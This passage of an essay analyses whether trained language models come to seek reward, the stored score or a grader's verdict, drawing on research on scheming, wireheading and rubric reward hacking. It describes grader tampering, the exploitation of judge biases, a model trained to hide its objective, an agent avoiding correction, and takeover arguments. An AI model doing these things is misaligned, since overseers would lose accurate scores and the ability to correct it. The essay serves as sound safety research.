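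As an invented example of the sizes involved, suppose a training run uses 200 graders and a pointer to what each one rewards takes 50 bits. Suppose also that the role description combines three concepts the model already has, such as "score", "receive" and "this episode", and that a pointer to each concept takes 50 bits too.

$$\text{list: } 200 \times 50 = 10{,}000 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad \text{role: } 3 \times 50 = 150 \text{ bits}$$

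The numbers are illustrative. A real list might be longer, since it would also have to record which grader scores which task and with what weight. Or it might be much shorter, because many graders reward the same sort of thing, and a single entry such as "the tests pass" could cover half of them.

With these numbers, the list is shorter than the role description for one or two graders, and the two are the same length for three. Each additional grader adds 50 bits to the list and nothing to the role description. The variety in a composite reward is therefore a weak objection to the claim that reward is a simple goal. It makes the role description look better by comparison, although a model that uses it must work out during each task what the grader wants. Other goals can also be described briefly by role, such as "do what the user meant".

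A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on AI Optimists in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize arguments that training will produce schemers. The reader argued that if a goal's complexity depended on how messy the training process was, a model trained on a tidy rule, such as "all pages linked from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes", would be much less likely to become deceptive than one trained on the mixture laboratories really use. They found this very implausible and asked who such a goal was meant to be simple for. They thought a close stand-in for reward could be just as simple for the model as a tidy prediction goal.

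At one parameter per bit, the 10,000-bit list would take up one hundred-millionth of a trillion-parameter model, and the role description far less. The list is also short enough to learn. Morris and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of useful information per attempt. Their run on word problems involved 90,000 attempts, which leaves room in principle for 10,000 bits about what graders reward.

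How much the 9,850-bit difference supports the simplicity argument for reward-seeking depends on how strongly training prefers short descriptions. If training prefers them only because a shorter goal frees parameters for other work, the role description frees 9,850 parameters out of a trillion, and almost any other difference between the two forms would outweigh that. If training instead behaves like a prior that halves the probability of a solution for each extra bit, the role description starts out ahead by a factor of 2^9850, a number with nearly 3,000 digits.

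### What "reward" still leaves open

The role description is short partly because it omits details, such as whether "score" means the stored number, the grader's verdict or the rater's approval. Carlsmith lists three further choices, which he admits are hazy, and each of them would change what a model does.

If developers score only one episode in ten, a model whose goal is the reward it actually receives has a reason to get its episode chosen for scoring, while a model whose goal is to do whatever would score well if scored does not. Carlsmith suggests that the first kind of goal may be less likely if training penalizes the resulting behaviour, for example because the model sometimes gives up reward to get its episode selected.

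The reward process can also change during training. Moonshot AI, for example, gradually removed its bonus for sub-agents that finished their work. A model that values the early process would keep collecting finished sub-tasks, while a model that values whatever process is currently in force would stop. Carlsmith thinks the second kind is more likely, because training corrects a model that keeps optimizing an outdated process. Unfortunately, the second kind also has more reason to influence what the process becomes.

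The remaining choice is between a concrete grader and what Carlsmith calls a platonic one. A model's goal could concern the output of a particular program on a particular machine, or a hypothetical judgement, such as what a careful panel of reviewers would think. The first goal gives the model a fairly clear incentive to interfere with the program. The effect of the second is less clear, though Carlsmith still worries that the model might seek power.

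If both options are equally likely beforehand, each choice adds one bit. All three choices would lengthen the role description from 150 bits to 153. That difference is too small to matter to any argument from simplicity, but the choices help determine whether a model has any reason to tamper with its grader.

They don't make reward-seeking as a whole less likely, either. In the same comment thread, Hubinger explains how he thinks such counts should work. He divides a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and assumes that the rival models differ only in the objective. Suppose the simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits, while specifying that a model has some long-term goal takes *l* bits and saying which goal takes *b* more. Hubinger counts every infinite string of bits that begins with the required bits. Any string that starts with the *l* bits for "some long-term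 goal" therefore belongs to the deceptive class, whatever follows, so the class as a whole takes only *l* bits. It can be more likely than the aligned objective even if every individual deceptive goal takes more than *a* bits.

The same reasoning applies to reward. In the invented example, "reward of some kind" takes 150 bits to specify, and each of the eight variants has one-eighth of the family's probability. An argument of this form could make reward-seeking look very likely without favouring the variants that would tamper over those that wouldn't.

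### Whose language?

Every count so far assumes a code, and the choice of code affects the result. Any idealized computer can imitate any other given a fixed set of extra instructions, so description lengths in two codes differ by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this difference because it is bounded. Carlsmith is not sure that they can do so here, and the invented example supports his doubt. The list and the role description differ in length by about 1.2 kilobytes, and a program that lets one language imitate another could easily be larger than that.

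*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) states that, on finite data, one could choose a programming language to match any measure of simplicity. For example, in a language with a one-word command for the entire list of 200 criteria, the list would be shorter to write than "maximize reward."

Hubinger accepts that the choice of idealized computer is open, and proposes picking one whose biases generalize about as well as machine learning does. One of the essay's authors replied that there was no reason to expect reasoning about such computers to carry over to neural networks. Belrose and Pope also argue that if the code is efficient, so that likely hypotheses get short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals sound simple are not evidence of which goals are likely.

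Counting the network's own parameters avoids having to choose a language, but the count then depends on the network. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many added parameters as Meta's Llama models to perform equally well. If the number needed for a maths skill varies that much between two families of models, the number needed for a goal may too.

### Is there a slot for the goal?

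The idea of a pointer assumes that a network keeps its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that training could change one without changing the other. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a network. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the network would have to retain information that is useless for its current goal in case it became useful for another, and could not take shortcuts that suit only one task. In practice, they say, training a whole network for a job usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

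They also argue that even an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. In their example, a hospital planning system uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate the chance that each plan leads to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The inner objective is a single, simple number. But if the system considers an enormous number of plans, it will find odd ones that fool the classifier rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators to prevent lawsuits. In one such plan, the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

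Belrose and Pope call their view goal reductionism: talk of goals summarizes patterns of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly every dot is a fly, natural selection favours both aims equally. Fodor assumed that the question had a definite answer, but Belrose and Pope hold that the frog has no precise inner target. They would presumably say the same about a model that has only encountered situations in which actual and conditional reward coincide.

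Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do help explain what people do. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they represent both that goal and how the flight serves it. He thinks that if future models plan this way, their goals will be real enough for the argument. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose sense.

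Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of a reward-seeker survives the objection, because the pattern of computation it requires could be spread across the whole network. The 50-bit estimate is harder to defend, because it is the number of bits needed to fill a slot. If the network has no slot, the cost of a goal would be the total change that training must make to the network, which could be much larger than a pointer and might differ from task to task. The experiment with 13 added numbers is more relevant here, because it measured how small a sufficient change could be without assuming that the network had any particular internal structure.

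### Does training prefer the shorter goal?

The strongest evidence for a preference for simple functions comes from untrained networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes work showing that most settings of a network's parameters produce fairly simple functions. Research by Pérez and colleagues supports a relation in which a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. That resembles the prior under which 9,850 bits would be decisive. But reinforcement learning of language models starts from a pretrained model, not random parameters, and the functions that are easy to reach from there may be quite different.

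The Levin bound, a theorem that limits a function's probability according to its complexity, may also prove less than it seems to. Carlsmith suspects that it is close to empty, because any probability distribution over functions allows a code that gives probable functions short names. He finds the experiments more informative because they measure complexity independently of probability, for example by how well a standard compression method works.

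*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* offers another way to count this cost, presenting the common practice of keeping a network's parameters small as a strong push towards algorithmically simple solutions. Whether this applies to reinforcement learning depends on the training settings. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set weight decay, the usual way of keeping parameters small, to zero in both stages of their training.

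Their study also shows how the same number of bits can look trivial or important. It contains a guarantee that a model's accuracy on new tasks will, with high probability, be no lower than its accuracy in training minus a penalty. With *C* for the length of the training update in bits, *m* for the number of tasks and *n* for the number of attempts at each, the penalty is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

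where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Zhu and colleagues had 456,285 maths problems and used 64 attempts and a δ of 0.05. If the update were only as long as the invented role description, 150 bits, the penalty would be about 1.3 percentage points. At 10,000 bits, the length of the list, it would be about 9.8 points. Next to a trillion parameters, the difference is nothing. Next to half a million training tasks, it is substantial.

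The guarantee holds however the trainers arrived at the update, though, so it is a reason to trust short solutions but not evidence that training tends to find them. Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may not. They trained a teacher in the ordinary way, trained a much smaller adapter to imitate it, and then rounded each number in the adapter to one of five levels. The result kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance and was on average 14,796 times more compressible, so a short solution existed that ordinary reinforcement learning had not produced. (Some of that ratio reflects the size of the adapter that the teacher started with, since a larger adapter has more numbers to store.) They showed this only on a model with 4 billion parameters.

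*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies a more general gap. Classical learning theory proves a link between simplicity and good performance on new data, but the proof concerns whole classes of models. Newer accounts, which have no equivalent proof, explain the success of large networks by saying that training tends to produce simple individual models. The paper also discusses work that traces this tendency to a common type of activation function, which suits image classification but works less well on tabular data.

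Carlsmith adds a reason to expect this preference for simplicity to be weaker for goals. A bias towards simple patterns may help a network model the world because real-world patterns tend to be simple. But a simple goal is no more accurate than a complex one, so the same bias need not determine the network's goals.

Belrose and Pope point to a different bias, towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. If this bias were strong, it would make training less likely to produce a model that behaves very differently depending on what it believes about its grader. But Højmark and colleagues found this behaviour in the late checkpoint of o3, so any such bias did not prevent it.

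The nearest evidence about broad and narrow solutions comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on many unrelated ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned in general. This suggests that training can produce a broad change even when a narrow one would do, which is roughly what a preference for the role description over the list would require. However, they did not study reward or measure description length, and they could have missed a narrow solution because they tried a limited set of schedules.

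They also found that the model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If goals behave similarly, how simple the goal "whatever score this episode gets" is for a model depends heavily on how the model already represents graders and scores when reinforcement learning begins, and counting concepts at 50 bits each will not measure that.

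## The stored number as the goal

The stored number is the easiest of the three candidates to locate physically. When the invented coding episode ends, the training program writes 0.73 into a machine's memory. After a maths episode it writes a 1 or a 0, and after a research report it writes a weighted sum. Each episode gets one number, regardless of which graders contributed to it. A model that aimed to make that number high could have the same goal across all its tasks, even if the graders or weights changed.

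### A number the model never sees

The training program computes the number only after the model finishes writing, and never includes it in the text the model reads. Richard Ngo has argued that a reward the model doesn't observe is hard to learn as a goal. The model can only learn about the number from pretraining text on how reinforcement learning works, or guess its value from things it sees, such as test results printed in a terminal.

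The timing also complicates tampering, because the 0.73 does not exist yet while the model is acting. To alter it, the model would have to leave something behind, such as an edited scoring script or a program that is still running when the score arrives.

How strongly a higher stored number reinforces an answer depends on the training code. Suppose a model replaced its 0.73 with 100 in a group of 32 answers where the other 31 all scored 0.70. The Olmo 3 method, which only subtracts the group average, gives that answer an advantage of about 96. The original GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, gives it about 5.5. It would give the same 5.5 if the model had written a billion, or 0.71, because one higher score among otherwise identical ones always gets the same standardized value in a group of that size.

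Outside training, there is usually no number to maximize. When a customer asks for the appointments function, no program computes a score, so the goal "make the number high" gives the model no guidance. The model might behave as if it were being scored, which is the conditional form of the goal. It might also suspect that it is still in training, or act on some other motivation. Every training episode had a number, so training didn't determine which of these the model would do.

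### The number on the screen

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent may pursue the number itself instead of what it represents. They analyse an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

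In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, which removes the usual worry that the reward is based on a bad measure. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the reward and chooses actions that raise it.

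The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. On the proximal model, it is the number that the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward perfectly, so the evidence cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

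Only the agent's initial leaning is left. If that leaning follows description length, the simpler model starts ahead and stays ahead.

Instead of waiting, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can have the opposite result, because the agent learns about its reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues mean this when they say that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people.

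An agent that now believes the proximal model does best by controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible, and by making sure that nobody can interfere. To get that far, Cohen needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
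4. Experiments are cheap.
5. With a wide enough range of actions, some way of taking over the world probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents at a game that it is possible to win.

Cohen doesn't treat these as certain. He has himself designed an agent that violates the planning assumption, and he expects an agent that cares only about the next few rewards to find experiments too expensive. That trade-off is easy to write down. If the agent gives the proximal model probability *p*, expects to gain *g* per step from exploiting it over *H* remaining steps, and pays *c* for the experiment, then the experiment is worthwhile only when

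$$p\,g\,H > c$$

In Cohen's example of an experiment not worth running, one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain. With rewards between 0 and 1, the left side is at most about five billionths.

Current language models fit this picture poorly. They usually get a single score at the end of an episode, so they can't use what an experiment shows to earn more reward in the same episode, and they don't see the score anyway. Training can partly replace the experiment. If the policy tampers in a few attempts and those attempts score higher, the update strengthens whatever led to the tampering, even though no agent compared any hypotheses. But this requires the policy to tamper successfully during training, and the update could just as easily strengthen a habit of editing certain files as a goal concerning the number.

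Cohen also responds to Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it sees, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with anything it sees. Cohen thinks that saying an agent "just wants to win at chess" means the same thing as calling it a reward maximizer with an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about where reward comes from. The remaining dispute is over how often training will create a bias that strong.

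He is also unpersuaded by Turner's comparison with human evolution, because evolution is slow and learns only from what actually happens. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a learning algorithm with a good model of the world could train a policy on imagined cases before they occurred.

This reply is most convincing for systems that observe their score. Cohen's example for chatbots is a person occasionally typing something like "perfect, that's great", which is the rater's approval in text form. For language models, then, his argument favours goals close to what the model sees, and the stored number is further from that than a printed test result or a compliment.

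### Does a composite reward help the number?

The third assumption, about initial plausibility, depends on simplicity. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a story about planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game, so a rational agent would never test the second. The assumption becomes reasonable once the agent's work already requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras, because "the number the camera sees" then adds little complexity. Coding agents already need much of that understanding.

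A composite reward probably strengthens the assumption. The magic box reports one thing, the state of the world, but the 0.73 is a weighted mix of three scores minus a length penalty, and no simple feature of the world corresponds to that. The obvious short description of what it measures is "how good the work is", but that predicts the wrong number whenever a grader errs, as with the mistaken test that demanded separate appointments. In Cohen's story, the agent has to hold up a piece of paper to discover that the number can differ from what it is meant to measure, while in a real training run ordinary episodes already show this.

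Cohen also describes a way to make the proximal model more complex. Trainers could occasionally cover the camera and press a button that declares the resulting reward void. The distal model would stay the same, but the proximal model would need an extra clause, "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". He suggests that such moves might make the proximal model so complex that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to study whether that is feasible. Existing pipelines contain a few such clauses by accident, such as the GLM-5 rule about crashed software environments. At the invented rate of 50 bits per concept, a handful of exceptions would add a few hundred bits to the description of "the number that counts", which is small compared with the 10,000-bit list of everything the graders reward.

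A model that pursued only test results would ignore the length penalty and lose 0.05 in the coding episode, so training favours the composite over any one verdict. But none of this distinguishes the stored number from "the graders' verdicts, combined the way the developers combine them", which is the same quantity one step earlier in the chain. The two could differ only if something interfered between the graders and the memory.

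### Changing the input, the function or the signal

In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao separates four behaviours that people tend to lump together. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws some of the same distinctions with diagrams in which arrows show what can cause what. The table applies both sets of distinctions to the appointments function to show what a model that pursued the stored number would do.

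| Gao's term | In the appointments example | Route from action to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Write wrong code that satisfies the mistaken test | action → state of the world → reward |
| Input tampering | Edit the file of test results that the scoring program reads | action → what the scorer observes → reward |
| Reward function tampering | Rewrite the scoring program so that failures count as passes | action → scoring function → reward |
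| Wireheading | Overwrite the final score after the scoring program has produced it | action → reward |

Honest work also takes the route in the top row. Everitt and colleagues do not give the bottom row its own diagram because they count tampering with the scoring program's output as a form of tampering with the function.

A model that cared only about the stored number would have no reason to prefer one row over another, except that some are easier or safer. The bottom row is the most revealing because overwriting the number changes nothing else. Nine tests still pass, and nobody thinks better of the code. Gao regards a policy of overwriting the number as about as close to reward-maximizing as an agent can get when it is part of the world it acts on. He also warns that changing the reward function is not the same as changing the model's goal, since the model may never have had the reward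 function as its goal.

The diagrams define precisely when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its observed reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid world where an agent is meant to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The implemented reward function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. The agent can also flip the sign of either reward itself by stepping on a particular tile. An agent that maximizes its observed reward ends up with both rewards at +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

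Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent without this incentive. It judges possible futures by its current reward function, so a future with a more generous function looks no better to it. One version anticipates that its later self will follow whatever function is then in force, so it protects its current function, avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other version ignores this, lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds. A commenter on Gao's post similarly proposes that an agent should evaluate its plans with its current values. Another replies that this depends on what those values are, and bets that values initialized from GPT-3 would rate a plan highly if it promised that typing a command would feel amazingly good.

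The diagrams can show that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. Everitt and colleagues also assume an agent that optimizes reward. They describe what such an agent would have reason to do, but do not address whether training would produce one.

An older result gives a sense of how confident an agent of this kind must be before it tampers. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, including its reward. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since the box pays 1 if it is real. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if every world without a box pays full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

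$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For an agent that expects 0.73 from honest work, the threshold is about 79%, and it rises towards 100% as the expected reward from honest work approaches the maximum. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximizing agent can replace the reward and leave its other observations intact, whereas their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to benefit from the box. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment modify the agent's code, the optimal reward-maximizer behaves, under certain conditions, exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

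### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tried a simple version of this on real models. In their study, the model writes the number itself, which removes the main obstacle described above.

Africa and Ting first prove that manipulation is the better choice when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action always earns 1, and honest work earns at most some lower amount *r*. The advantage is at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent cares about later rewards. If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, writing "1" is a manipulating action of this kind.

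They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. The training method was essentially the textbook update formula, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline, over 500 rounds that cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- In **Control**, the model answers, and the reward is the true score.
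- In **Honest**, the model answers and then grades its own answer, but the reward is still the true score.
- In **Selfgrade**, the model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference comes from letting the self-grade control the reward. On summarization with Llama, the reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average true score. Inflation under Selfgrade was about 0.92 on summarization and 0.20 on film reviews, while under Honest it was about 0.55 on summarization and near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

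So more than half of the inflation on summarization was there without any incentive, and giving the models control of the reward added roughly 0.37. Even the 0.55 may overstate how overconfident the models were, because the true score was ROUGE. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good sentence worded differently can score low.

The update formula explains why the summaries did not improve under Selfgrade. Only the model judged them, so a good summary earned more than a bad one only if the model happened to grade it higher. Once nearly every grade was close to 0.95, the baseline was too, and the updates shrank towards zero regardless of the summary's quality. Inflation did not always prevent learning, however, as Mistral still reached 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

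This is good evidence of an incentive and of how quickly training responds to one, but not that either model had the stored number as its goal. The model writes the grade as text, and the training program copies it into the reward, so the goals "write a high grade" and "make the stored number high" lead to the same behaviour. The formula would strengthen a habit of ending with "1" even in a model with no concept of reward. Telling the two goals apart would require breaking the link after training, for instance by convincing the model that low grades now earn the reward, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader. Africa and Ting report only behaviour during training.

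They also point out that both models are small and that grade inflation is about the simplest possible manipulation. They expect that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, to influence whether people trust or deploy them. A high grade would then be a means to something else, so the inflation would be even weaker evidence that the model cared about the number.

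## The grader's verdict as the goal

The grader's verdict, such as nine tests passed out of ten, comes one step before the stored number. Africa and Ting's models wrote their own verdicts. Most policies are graded by something else, but they can often predict the verdict. A coding agent can run the tests, and some tasks list their grading criteria. Otherwise, the wording of a request usually indicates what a checker would look for.

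### One grader, or whatever does the grading

"The grader's verdict" covers two goals. The particular goal is a good verdict from one grader, such as the test file in the current folder or the Qwen3 32B judge that scored Olmo 3's chat answers. The general goal is for the model's work to pass, whatever grader judges it. Redwood Research describes something close to the general goal, "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task", and places it slightly earlier in the causal chain than reward.

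While the grader stays the same, both goals lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the developers replace the test suite for the appointments function, including the mistaken test, with a rubric judge. A model with the particular goal might keep writing code for a test that no longer exists. A model with the general goal tries to satisfy the new judge, so it merges the 9-to-10 and 10-to-11 appointments as the user wanted.

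The goals also lead to different behavior when a model doubts that the grader it can see is the one that counts. Højmark and colleagues show hand-picked transcripts in which the prompt describes a grader with one preference and users or company leaders with another. In one, the model sides with the users because it expects graders to reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' style. A model that aimed to satisfy the grader described in the prompt would have followed that grader's preference instead.

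Some test-gaming involves neither goal. A model may have a habit of hard-coding the outputs that tests expect. Redwood Research does not count such rote patterns as fitness-seeking. The habit could persist even if the model learned that the tests no longer mattered.

### Why the general goal could be cheap

Pretraining text contains many examples of people being judged, such as exam advice, marking schemes, code reviews, referees' reports and complaints about unfair teachers. A model therefore probably understands graders before any grader scores it. A reader commenting on Højmark and colleagues' results suggested that a prompt such as "solve this task" resembles schoolwork enough to activate the concept of a grader. Pretraining text would also teach a model that guessing the grader's preferences is a normal way to get better marks, since students work out what a particular teacher rewards.

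Højmark and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their method works only if the model already has a concept that matches the grader they describe. They argue that any capable model has good reason to represent its grader, user and developer.

If "getting a pass" is already a single concept for the model, the general goal would only need to point to it, just as "pass the exam" is enough instruction for a student who has sat many exams. In the invented example from earlier, the goal might then take only 50 bits, a third of the length of "maximize whatever score this episode gets".

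A model can also pursue the general goal after training, when no training program computes a score. A customer's project may have tests, and a colleague may review the code. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader. A model that wants to pass can therefore act on its goal with fewer assumptions than a model that wants a large number in a training computer's memory.

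### Why a short goal can still be hard to pursue

Verifiers, rubric judges and reward models accept different things, and even two judges with the same rubric may disagree. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several candidate judges with the majority view of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% for medical questions and 76% for science questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62% for medical questions, mainly because it credited criteria that the majority rejected.

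These differences don't make the general goal longer, but they do make it harder to act on, because the model must know or work out what each grader accepts. When it has little to go on, the user's request may be its best guide. Suppose the model can't see the tests for the appointments function and gives probability *q* to the tests requiring touching appointments to stay separate, contrary to the request. Then

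$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{merge}) = 1-q, \qquad P(\text{pass}\mid\text{keep separate}) = q$$

so a model that only wants to pass does as the user asked whenever *q* is below one half. For a hidden test suite, *q* might be 0.05. If the model opens the test file and finds the mistaken test, *q* rises to nearly 1, and the same goal now produces the wrong code. Visible criteria make the verdict easier to aim at, and they also make it easier to hack.

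### A model taught what reward models like

An experiment on hidden objectives bears fairly directly on whether one learned goal can cover many quirks of a grader. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the original. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated it with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the model.

They first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour answers that, for example, add a country's population in parentheses, use unnecessary decimal places, recommend films or encourage people to vote. The documents provided the knowledge that a model with a general goal would need to pursue it.

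Sheshadri and colleagues next trained the model to use that knowledge. They sampled several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many relevant biases it exploited. They then paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. They held five biases out of this stage by removing any data in which one of them was relevant or appeared in an answer.

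To test the result, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the five held-out ones and five of the 46 that DPO had covered. DPO made the model exploit both groups more. When they instead trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, the exploitation did not spread to the held-out biases.

A collection of 46 separate habits would not explain why five biases outside the collection also became stronger. A single goal, "do what reward models score highly", combined with what the model had read about reward models, explains it easily. When researchers asked about its odd habits, the model could also state that the biases "do not reflect actual human preferences", so it could at least describe a reward model's verdict as different from what people want. (A later training stage taught it to hide its objective, and its confessions fell to nearly zero.)

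Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into more interpretable features. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it processed documents describing them. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and somewhat to machine learning text. The feature's activity across biases suggests a common mechanism, but it doesn't cleanly represent "reward model".

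All the biases came from one set of documents, so the model might instead have learned to do the things those documents describe, without aiming for what reward models score highly. The experiment does not test whether the model would also cater to a test suite or a rubric judge. The researchers also built the goal deliberately, so their result is evidence that a model can hold one goal covering many quirks, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce such a goal.

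### How policies find a judge's weaknesses

Policies in ordinary training don't receive documents about their graders' biases. They have to stumble on them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by planting known biases in a judge. Their reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

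where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge and *b* is 1 if the answer shows a chosen quirk and 0 otherwise. The quirks were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one quirk in each run.

In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. This exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and generally earlier when the quirk had accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. On instruction following, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation of those words began at step 116. Good answers were less likely than bad ones to contain self-praise (0.53), and exploitation of self-praise began at step 478.

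This pattern doesn't require a model that thinks about its judge. The updates that strengthened good answers would also have strengthened any quirk that came with them, and the bonus could then strengthen the quirk directly. The policy learned what one particular judge accepts, quite possibly without any goal about verdicts.

Other exploits look more like attempts to persuade the judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had a judge regrade the suspicious answers and quote supporting text for each criterion. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. A claim such as "this meets every requirement" might fool many careless judges, so it would suit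 a model with the general goal of getting a favorable verdict. But training could also have reinforced an accidental boast because it raised the score, without the policy understanding why.

### Whether the exploits work on another judge

If a policy has learned the weaknesses of one judge, its gains should shrink when another judge scores the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At each checkpoint, their panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. They defined the exploitation rate as

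$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous checkpoint.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off, so most of the late gains did not carry over to the panel's score. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 28% without an upward trend.

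Mahmoud and colleagues found similar evidence in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, although the judge's scores kept rising. This suggests that the later gains came from the judge's mistakes and not from following the rubric better.

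However, both judges made the same types of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size: the answer met only part of the criterion, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or the judge accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. A policy that learned to mention everything vaguely would have some success with both judges.

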